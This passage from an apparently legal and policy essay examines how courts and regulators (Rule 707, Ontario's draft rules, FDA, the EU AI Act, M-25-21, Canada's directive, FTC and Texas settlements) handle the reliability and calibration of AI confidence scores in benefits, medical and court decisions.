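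Capra called this a common misconception, because existing law already makes AI output easier to admit than comparable expert testimony. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for a similar reason, that AI output often functions like expert testimony. *Gafford* supports Capra's account of the current law. But the critics were right that the August text listed the standards without saying that a party would normally need an expert to meet them, and the redraft largely answers that criticism. LCJ's later *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI output at trial if no expert is there to cross-examine, and the redraft does not answer that question. Under the redraft, the claimant could call her own expert or introduce contrary data, but at her own expense.

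Others thought the rule was premature. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to see what problems arose before writing a rule that might soon be out of date. A statement in the hearing papers (U.S. Courts, 2026) reports that a search of case law up to January 2026 found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

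The case law only modestly strengthens the supporters' argument. An AirTag may not count as artificial intelligence under the redraft. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued St Louis police after officers arrested and jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match, and a judge allowed his claim about their lack of training to proceed. A rule about trial evidence would not have prevented that arrest. Output from Cybercheck and the disputed DNA programs did reach courtrooms, but the developer or an analyst usually testified, so Rule 702 or its state equivalents could already apply.

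However, a search of reported cases will miss many examples. Judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody challenges. Defence lawyers in two Ohio murder trials, for example, failed to challenge Cybercheck in time. Some defendants also plead guilty before any hearing. The lack of reported cases is a fair reason to draft carefully, but it is weak evidence that the problem does not exist.

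Some commenters wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards instead of Rule 702's. Capra answered that the same software would then face different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it. He also thought judges were already applying Rule 702 to AI without difficulty. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case from 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation but could not recall what he had typed. The judge tried Copilot himself, got a different figure each time from the same prompt, and found no evidence that it was reliable. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge admitted an engineer's testimony because the engineer had used ChatGPT only to confirm conclusions he had already reached. The two rulings are consistent, and neither judge needed a special rule for AI.

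Critics also worried about cost. The retired judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Maura Grossman, who strongly supported the rule, replied that with early disclosure and good case management, courts would not need to hold a *Daubert* hearing in every case. Early disclosure would also help the claimant, who needs to know about the software's score well before the trial to have any chance of testing it.

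### Where the proposal stood at the end of 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its redraft for comment. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) described this as an agreement to "dramatically delay action". The committee wanted technical and legal experts to examine the draft first and advise on whether any rule was necessary. According to LCJ, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026.

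The experts were also to consider a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used AI to fabricate the item. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee planned to hold this rule in reserve because few judges had encountered the problem. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. If the rule takes effect, parties may try to meet the first requirement with a detector's score, such as "87% likely to be AI-generated". That score would need the same scrutiny as the caseworker's 92%, including a check of the detector's false positive rate on genuine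 recordings.

No version of Rule 707 was in force or open for public comment in November and early December 2026. *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, lists Rules 104 and 902 as the evidence rules open for comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project while disputes continued over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI. The committee has agreed that if it revives the rule, the redraft will need a new round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

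In the meantime, the claimant's lawyer can argue, as the defence did in *Gogic*, that the government has not authenticated the page. The lawyer can also use the committee's five considerations as a list of what to ask for, though the judge would have no duty to follow them.

### Ontario's draft rules and action by US states

Ontario's proposed rules for civil cases cover any evidence that a party acknowledges AI produced, in whole or in part, whether or not an expert testifies. Wilbur (2026) explains in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence of validity and reliability. Priority goes to bias that comes from unrepresentative samples or amounts to discrimination prohibited by Ontario's Human Rights Code. If a court finds that a party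 offered AI-generated material without disclosing its origin, the material is presumed inadmissible under the draft.

The treatment of prompts is the most useful addition to the American list. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that wrote the rules, gives the example of an employer who asks an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues. Asking about the worker's *lack* of productivity would produce a materially different answer. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and solicitor-client privilege may protect them, so the draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them. A judge can require disclosure, and may exclude the evidence if the party offering it refuses.

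The prompt might show how a confidence score was produced. If the instructions to the benefits software include "end each line with a percentage", the 92% is only confidence stated in words, and the government would need test results to show that it means anything. The prompt might also have asked for "evidence that the claimant has recovered", which could produce a one-sided summary with high scores. A provider's standing instructions are less likely to reveal legal strategy than a lawyer's own questions, so a judge would have less reason to protect them from disclosure, although the provider might claim a trade secret.

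The Ontario committee has sent its rules to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected the revised text in November 2026. They are rules of civil procedure, so they would not apply to criminal trials, where the American supporters of Rule 707 saw the greatest need.

Some US states have acted on related problems. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This could deter a lawyer from offering a fake video, but the caseworker's page is an authentic printout even if the 92% is unreliable. On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to study how courts can use AI safely and recommend safeguards, training and oversight. Its announced tasks do not include writing a reliability standard for AI evidence.

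## What regulators already require in medicine and public administration

Rules of evidence apply only once a dispute reaches court, but device regulators and government departments can demand proof before software affects a patient or a claimant. Most of their rules concern the accuracy of the system as a whole, so a product can satisfy them while showing confidence scores that nobody has checked.

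### What FDA recommends for AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Its fullest account of the evidence it wants from AI products is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing the draft as a second-tier item. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a top priority on 1 October 2026 for the following twelve months. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer could use another method that satisfied the underlying law.

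The draft is for manufacturers who want permission to sell a device, not for the hospitals that use it. FDA recommends that they test the software on data from clinical sites other than those used to build it, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers keep the test data away from the developers, set the criteria for success in advance, and explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they will sell. Where clinicians make the final decision, the test may need to compare clinicians working with and without the software.

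These are sound protections against the faults described in earlier sections, but the hospital that buys the product is not one of the three test sites. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at four health systems to catch the same share of cases. A manufacturer could follow FDA's advice at three of those systems and still leave the fourth with the wrong threshold.

The labelling, which includes instructions and on-screen information, should give users the main results. FDA's examples of suitable measures are AUROC, sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device flags), specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears), and predictive values. Manufacturers should give a confidence interval for every estimate and report results for important groups and for each threshold a user can select. Patients should get their own material if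 they operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it.

The FDA comes closer than most regulators to covering the confidence score. Manufacturers should explain what the model's output means, how they calibrated it, and any extra figure displayed to put the output in context. Tools that predict a patient's future health may also need a calibration analysis. But the example measures for the labelling do not include calibration, and they can miss a badly calibrated score.

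Suppose a device gives perfectly calibrated probabilities of pneumonia and flags every patient at 50% or above. The manufacturer then halves the distance between each displayed probability and 100%, so 50% becomes 75% and 84% becomes 92%, and raises the threshold to 75%. The device still flags the same patients and ranks them in the same order, so its AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values are unchanged. But among patients displayed at 92%, 16 in 100 do not have pneumonia, compared with 8 in 100 if the display were calibrated.

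Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions after a device goes on sale. A score that is eight points too high would seldom lead to such a report, because nobody would notice the error in a single case. Regular monitoring could find it, but the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market through a 510(k), the route for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can make monitoring a condition of approval for the riskiest devices.

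### Risk scores that FDA chooses not to regulate

Some software avoids this review. US law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. In 2022, FDA considered a risk score for a specific disease too specific an output to qualify for this exclusion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the agency deleted this statement from its January 2026 guidance.

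The change did not exempt every score. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA instead gave examples of risk-scoring software that it could regulate but does not plan to, a policy known as enforcement discretion. One example is software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic details. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the exemption does not cover software whose input data have no established relevance to its recommendation. FDA can also withdraw its enforcement discretion without a change in the law.

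FDA treats urgent predictions differently. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the agency as keeping oversight of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. It is not entirely clear which urgent predictions this covers, because the agency removed most of its earlier language about time-critical decisions. The National Law Review reports that the old rule survives in at least one place, which it says may be a mistake. Hardian Health's reading that urgency still matters is more convincing, because the 24-hour example would otherwise make little sense. A sepsis alert would probably remain a device for the same reason.

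For slower predictions, the new policy removes the main occasion for anyone outside the company to ask for a calibration table. Suppose doctors offer a drug to patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack is above 10%, and a program reports twice each patient's true risk. Patients with a true risk between 5% and 10% would be offered the drug because of the error. The FDA's leniency is easier to defend for a published formula that a doctor can check by hand than for a model that combines hundreds of variables.

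A risk score also differs from a confidence score in what it predicts. "12% risk of a heart attack" is about a patient, while "92% confident" beside a line in a medical summary is about the software's own output. FDA's change of policy on disease risk therefore doesn't settle how it would treat confidence scores. If the software only summarises records, it may not be a medical device at all, and FDA would then regulate neither number on the caseworker's screen.

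### Updates that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that changes a device significantly may need new permission to sell it, which discourages improvements, including better calibration. FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effect they could have. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. FDA's current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

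This arrangement would suit a score that needs regular recalibration. A plan might allow the company to refit the score every six months on 2,000 newly checked cases and release the new version only if, on 1,000 other cases, accuracy in the top band stayed above 95% and AUROC did not fall. The FDA could judge that rule once instead of reviewing every update. But the plan is optional, and a company can plan only for changes it controls. If its product relies on another company's language model, that company may change the model without warning.

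### FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten things a manufacturer might have to test. One is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", under which false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. Others include whether the device answers repeated or reworded questions consistently and whether it performs equally well for different groups. This is the closest FDA has come to treating confidence as something to test separately.

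Manufacturers would test the finished product, not the language model alone. They might then have to confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, using methods such as old patient records, a silent trial (which the FDA calls "shadow deployment") or a prospective study. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A language model could help grade the answers, but it would have to be as independent of the manufacturer as a human expert.

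None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for comment that does not propose rules or decide whether the agency has the power to make them. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, because the main guidance on AI devices came years after a similar FDA paper in 2019.

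The paper also sets no pass mark. Covington notes that FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the paper does not discuss how to derive acceptance criteria for a product whose output varies. She thinks this question should come before the choice of test. Without an answer, a manufacturer could measure calibration carefully and still not know whether an error of five percentage points was acceptable.

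FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this, partly because early studies can bankrupt small companies. Lenz observes that FDA has long allowed such a trade in principle but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Regulators elsewhere are still deciding what to count as a hallucination. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, counts factual inaccuracies, fabricated content and nonsensical outputs as hallucinations. This is broader than the test suggested earlier for summaries, which was whether the file supports them.

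### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers hospitals, benefits offices and courts. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

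Three articles matter most for scores. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy, give results for particular groups where appropriate, and help the deployer interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results suggest that awareness alone has little effect.

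None of the three articles mentions calibration or confidence scores. The provider of the benefits software could declare that 95% of its summary lines are correct and argue that it had met Article 15. A regulator could reply that Article 13 applies to the "92%" because it is part of the output, and the caseworker cannot interpret it without knowing how often lines marked 92% are right. That reading is sensible, but the Act does not state it explicitly, and a provider could answer that the Act requires a metric for the system, not for every number it displays.

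The software might not count as high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. A provider could argue that summarising a file is preparatory because the caseworker makes the decision, but the summary has largely decided the claim if she skips the file because the screen shows 92%. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's health, so the exemption depends largely on whether the summary evaluates the claimant's health or only repeats what is in the file.

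Under the EU AI Act, a provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the system's data must suit the setting where it will be used. Providers of benefits systems normally assess their own compliance, while many medical devices go to an independent assessor. Deployers of high-risk systems like those used for benefits must tell people when the system makes or helps make a decision about them. People significantly affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, but the Act gives them no general right to see the system's test results.

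These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for benefits and court systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

### Government departments in the US and Canada

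US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people. The budget office presumes that many uses in healthcare and benefits decisions are high-impact.

For each such use, the agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't provide access to the underlying model, the agency can send the system questions and examine the answers, which is enough to build a calibration table. The agency must also assess the system's impact, have that assessment reviewed by someone who did not develop the system, train the staff who use it, monitor its performance, and offer people human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April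 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies have complied. Agencies must publish a compliance plan and an annual inventory of AI uses, which helps outsiders find a system and ask about it, but neither document has to include error rates. M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention calibration, so an agency could test whether summaries are right without testing the confidence percentages beside them. Its minimum practices also don't include notifying the claimant that AI was involved.

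The phrase "principal basis" creates the same difficulty as Europe's exemption for preparatory tasks. An agency could argue that the caseworker relies on the whole file and that the summary only saves time. Whether that is true depends on what she does, which the agency could learn from computer logs. If staff open the file for only 5% of summary lines scored above 90%, the summary is the principal basis for many decisions, whatever the office manual requires.

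Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers technology that assists a federal official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects could be. A system that could wrongly refuse someone a disability benefit would probably fall at level II or III, since the harm could be serious but an appeal might reverse it.

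At level II and above, the department must obtain a peer review and publish either the review or a plain-language summary of it. The reviewer might be a university researcher, a specialist contractor or a qualified expert from another part of government. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department must also check data for unintended bias, monitor outcomes, keep the right to test proprietary software, and explain to people how and why it reached a decision about them.

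The claimant would therefore learn more in Canada than under M-25-21, and an expert who had not worked on the system would have reviewed it. But the Canadian directive doesn't require the reviewer to examine confidence scores.

### Two cases about advertised accuracy

Consumer protection law requires no approval before sale, but a company must be able to support what it advertises. In September 2024, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had used it. Pieces had advertised a rate of "critical" or "severe" hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

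By the rule for tests without an error, supporting a claim that the severe hallucination rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent checks with no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours. The claim also depends on the unit used to calculate the rate and on what counts as severe.

Under the five-year settlement, Pieces must either explain what any advertised accuracy metric means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about the limits of its products and known or foreseeable harmful uses. Pieces paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case is not evidence of the software's true error rate.

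The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, the developers had trained or adjusted the model only for academic writing, although Workado told customers that a wider range of material had been used.

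The FTC finalised its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how effective its detectors are unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It also had to notify customers of the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports. The order doesn't prescribe a test, so a company could still test on texts that suit its detector, though it would have to defend that choice if the FTC asked.

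Both cases concerned overall rates in advertising, not the number attached to an individual output, but the same principle could apply to that number. A provider whose product displays "92% confident" is making a factual claim to the user, and without test results it has nothing to support that claim. Regulators would have a harder case if the provider described the number as an internal ranking or warned in the contract that it was not a probability.

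### The regimes compared

The table compares the main requirements. FDA's column describes draft recommendations, and the EU's describes duties that do not yet apply.

| | FDA draft on AI devices | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive | Pieces and Workado settlements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testability | Criteria set before the test | Metrics and thresholds set before the test | Tests that reflect expected real use | Data checked for bias, outcomes monitored | Pieces must define its metrics |
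| Error rate | Several measures with confidence intervals | Declared accuracy at an "appropriate" level | No required measure | No required measure | Evidence needed for advertised rates |
| Independent review | FDA, for devices that need its permission | Outside assessor for many devices, usually not for benefits systems | Agency reviewer who did not develop the system | Qualified experts from level II upwards | Auditor optional for Pieces |
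| Standards | Voluntary, recognised by FDA | Voluntary, but following them brings a presumption of compliance | None for scores | None for scores | None |
| Local validation | Several sites, not every buyer's | Data must suit the setting, no trial at each site | Agency tests its own use | Department checks its own use | None |
| Disclosure | FDA and users | Deployers, with notice to affected people | Public inventory | Public assessment, with notice and explanation | Customers |
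| Confidence score itself | Explanation of calibration, but no standard measure | Not named, though Article 13 may cover it | Not named | Not named | Only if advertised |

The gap is widest in the last row of the table. No regime listed requires providers to publish how often outputs are correct at each confidence level. None sets a general limit on errors among outputs that staff accept without checking, although the FDA can reject an individual device whose results are too poor.

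Coverage is also uneven. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested are not medical devices, and the EU's category for courts covers judges and those acting for them, not private law firms. In the US, a lawyer who buys such a tool relies mainly on advertising law and the contract for protection. Neither the FDA nor M-25-21 covers state benefits offices, so neither would have required Michigan's unemployment agency to test MiDAS before using it.

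## How much regulators should require

Legislators could close these gaps by making the Daubert factors legal conditions for selling or using a score. But judges developed the factors for trials, and a regulator's job differs from a judge's in ways that affect what it should require.

### From one trial to thousands of claims

A judge rules on one expert in one dispute, where the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for faults. When a regulator approves benefits software, the decision covers every claim the software will process, and most claimants will never know enough to object. Probably nobody will look for faults unless the regulator does it or pays somebody else to.

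Deciding once for everyone also has advantages. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, the law professor Faigman (2025) separates general scientific questions from those specific to a case, and would have judges decide the general ones and juries the specific ones. The cancer risk from glyphosate, a weedkiller, is the same in Brooklyn as in Manhattan, but whether it caused one plaintiff's cancer matters only to that case. One general question about a confidence score is whether lines marked 90–94% are right as often as the provider says, and a regulator can answer it with more care than a caseworker or an appeal judge. Somebody in the office still has to judge whether this claimant's file resembles the files in the test, because that question is specific to the case.

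The comparison with glyphosate fails in one respect, because a chemical stays the same, while a provider can replace its product's language model overnight. A regulator's approval should therefore lapse when the product changes, and checks should continue between approvals.

Software errors also repeat. Suppose a caseworker overlooks a recorded treatment 5% of the time, and a different caseworker reads the file again on appeal. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it only 0.25% of the time. If both rely on the same software summary, and it leaves out the treatment in 5% of files, the rate stays at 5% after appeal. People's mistakes overlap too, since some files are hard for everyone, but less completely. However, once someone finds a fault in software, the office can search for every claim it affected and reopen them, which it can't do for scattered human mistakes.

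Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable, and there is a good case for putting the same burden on the provider of a confidence score. The provider knows how it produces the score and can pay for tests from its sales revenue. If the regulator had to prove a score unreliable before restricting it, a provider could avoid restrictions by not testing its product.

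### How far *Daubert* binds US agencies

*Daubert* does not bind federal agencies, because it interprets the rules of evidence, which apply only in court. But in *Niam v. Ashcroft*, Posner (2004) wrote that its "spirit" does apply to agencies. One of the cases concerned Peter Blagoev, a Bulgarian seeking asylum. The immigration judge relied on an anonymous State Department report that conditions in Bulgaria had improved. He excluded a political scientist's sworn statement to the contrary, after refusing to let her testify by telephone because she was in Prague. Posner thought it odd for an agency to screen experts more strictly than a court would, and ordered a new hearing. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it demanded proof from the claimant's doctor while accepting its own software's 92% confidence score.

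The U.S. Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how little evidence an agency may need. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. An expert working for the agency testified that 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs were suited to someone with his disabilities. She said the numbers came partly from her own surveys, which she declined to hand over because they were in confidential client files. His lawyer suggested removing the names, but the hearing judge said he would not require the surveys in any form, and refused benefits for the years before Biestek turned fifty.

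Courts must accept an agency's findings in such cases if "substantial evidence" supports them, which means only "more than a mere scintilla". Biestek argued that an expert's testimony can never meet that standard if the expert refuses a request for the data behind it. Six justices disagreed, holding that it depends on the case, though Justice Kagan wrote that producing the data would be best practice. They did not decide whether the evidence against Biestek was sufficient. Justice Gorsuch thought it plainly was not. He pointed out that the published statistics were not detailed enough to be the source of the expert's numbers, so the expert could have made them up.

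An office that refused a claim because of a line marked 92% might therefore win in court without producing a calibration table. The claimant would also be in a weaker position than Biestek. The agency had to prove that he could do other work, but a claimant must first prove her impairment, and "No treatment for heart failure since 2023" counts against her there.

The Regulatory Review's *Has the Supreme Court Endorsed the Use of Junk Science* (2019) criticises the decision and proposes a compromise in which agencies could still hear any evidence, but courts would apply the Daubert criteria when reviewing the agencies' reasons. This is workable because agencies, unlike juries, have to explain their findings. But it would help only people who go to court, and few benefit claimants do.

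### Regulatory *Daubert* and its critics

Lawyers had proposed a broader version of this idea, called "regulatory *Daubert*", in the early 2000s. Raul and Dwyer (2003) complained that judges deferred too readily to the science behind federal rules, especially those of the Environmental Protection Agency. They wanted courts to ask whether an agency's methods were valid, whether its evidence was relevant and supported the conclusion, and whether it had disclosed its assumptions and uncertainties. The agency would also have to show that it had considered every important factor and reasoned rationally from the facts to its choice. Judges would defer to an agency that met all these tests.

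Raul and Dwyer conceded that *Daubert* could not be "exported wholesale" to agencies. They based their test on the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts already use to strike down arbitrary decisions. Two courts had rejected the idea by then. The Seventh Circuit, one of the two, called such review intrusive and unnecessary but accepted that it might lead agencies to document their science better.

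Critics feared that the test would paralyse regulation. A company that disliked a rule could delay it for years by attacking each supporting study in turn, much as the majority did with the experts' studies in *Joiner*. Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, believes that *Daubert* has improved expert evidence in court but calls regulatory *Daubert* a "non-starter". He argues that judges are probably no better at science than agencies, and that agencies often have to speculate about future risks, whereas Rule 702 excludes speculation about past events. Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, objected that the reformers had no meaningful evidence of the problem they wanted to solve. An article published by the Oklahoma Bar Association describes regulatory *Daubert* as the minority view.

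These objections have less force against a rule that makes providers test their scores. Demanding more proof in the EPA's case leaves a possibly dangerous chemical on sale, while in the benefits office it means that caseworkers keep reading files, which is slow but familiar. Staff can also check a score's accuracy against old files, so nobody has to speculate about it. The paralysis could return, however, if providers could sue over every limit and make the regulator prove that 5% was the right number. A legislature could reduce that risk by stating in the law that the provider has the burden of proof.

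Bernstein makes an exception for hearings on whether something injured a particular person, where each side has its own expert and *Daubert* can counter the experts' partisanship. A disputed benefit claim is similar, except that the claimant often has no expert.

The US government has since imposed comparable criteria on its own science. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order of May 2025, calls for work that is reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, structured so that hypotheses can be falsified, and subject to unbiased peer review. An office buying summary software could argue that the order doesn't apply because the purchase isn't a scientific activity.

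Good criteria also need independent people to apply them. Wagner (2025), in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, argues that political officials control the work of US agency scientists and the choice of outside peer reviewers, often without disclosing it. She would have courts defer more to agencies that document their reliability. Her criticism matters for AI because a government that wants software to cut its costs has a reason to choose lenient reviewers. Reviewers may therefore need protection from the agency as well as from the provider.

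### How well courts have applied the factors

The courts' experience suggests that giving officials the five factors is not enough. Faigman writes that judges soon recited the factors but "rarely substantively applied" them. Firearms examiners, for example, have routinely told juries that a cartridge case came from one gun to the practical exclusion of every other gun in the world. Research does not support that claim. Courts had long admitted evidence based on the method by 2016, when PCAST found only one well-designed study of its error rate.

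*Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". He was treating verdicts he had helped produce as proof that he was right. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it counted every unappealed refusal as correct.

Many judges were poorly prepared to challenge such answers. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) reports a survey of 400 state judges. They overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea behind the testing factor, and only 4% of error rate. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from CSAFE, a US research centre on forensic statistics, found that judges still tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods. Judges with more training reported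 excluding more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or sceptical judges may have sought more training.

The courts have a reasonable defence. Judges in the CSAFE survey underestimated error rates much less than lawyers and laypeople did, so the obvious alternatives to judges are worse. Studies of published opinions suggest that judges examined experts more actively after *Daubert*, though they still relied heavily on general acceptance. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) proposes counting any direct assessment of a method's validity as use of the error-rate factor. On that view, a judge who asks whether a method measures what the expert says it measures may be dealing with error without using the term. Judges also depend on what the parties bring them and cannot order a study when none exists.

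A regulator can order one and employ statisticians, but it would still need more precise instructions than judges received. Koehler (2018) calls *Daubert*'s guidance "sensible, but vague", because it doesn't specify how low an error rate must be. An official given the same five factors and no numerical limit could approve almost anything.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, base their requirements on the decision instead of the technique. An institution that relies on a claim about a person would have to write a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for that claim and that use. They derive this duty from a 2017 Indian Supreme Court ruling on privacy and dignity. They argue that if the state must justify collecting information about someone, it should also have to justify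 what it infers from that information.

The paper does not mention *Daubert*, but its seven questions can be set beside the five factors.

| Question in the Validity Case | In the benefits office | Nearest Daubert factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What claim supports the decision? | "The file shows no treatment" or "she has recovered" | Testing |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Whether a lack of records shows a lack of illness | None |
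| What could undermine the inference? | Missing hospital records, or no access to a doctor | Testing and error rate |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Tests on similar claims and files | None, though Rule 702 covers it |
| What reliance is justified? | Accepting a line, or refusing the whole claim | None |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named official who can correct the decision | None |
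| When must reliance change? | A new model, or a new type of file | None |

The second question exposes a problem that no accuracy test can solve. Let *o* stand for what the records contain and *z* for a fact they do not contain, such as whether the claimant has recovered. Then:

> p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The office can learn from reading files how often each kind of record occurs, p(o), but not how often the hidden fact goes with that record, q. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claimants have no recorded treatment since 2023. Perhaps 160 of them recovered and 40 could not get an appointment, or perhaps 60 recovered and 140 could not get one. The files would look the same in both cases, so reading another 10,000 would not help. The office would have to ask the claimants or have doctors examine them. A statement that is 100% certain to match the file can therefore be a bad reason to refuse a benefit.

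After assessing a Validity Case, a regulator could reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must rewrite or withdraw it. If the evidence is too weak, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the regulator permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend it and reconsider past decisions. The duty to reconsider past decisions goes beyond *Daubert*, since a judge who excludes an expert doesn't reopen the expert's earlier cases.

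The proposal could become as vague in practice as *Daubert* did. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold, with good reason, because errors differ in how much harm they do and whether that harm can be undone. But without a threshold, assessors would have to decide case by case, and two of them might disagree about the same product. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the approach and that a completed template "provides no assurance" by itself. A regulator could set fixed limits for particular uses and use the Validity Case to settle what a confidence score means and what it may justify.

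### Five instruments

Disclosure is the lightest rule a regulator could impose. A provider that has already tested its score can publish the results for almost nothing, and expert buyers can then compare products. But a provider that has done no tests could comply by admitting it, and the Wisconsin warnings about COMPAS showed that people may do little with such an admission. A rule can also require too much disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Deconstructing Regulatory Science* reports that nearly 1,000 scientists signed a letter against an EPA proposal to limit the agency's use of studies whose underlying data were not public. Tests of medical software depend on files that nobody should publish, so the rule should require providers to publish their results and give confidential access to the data.

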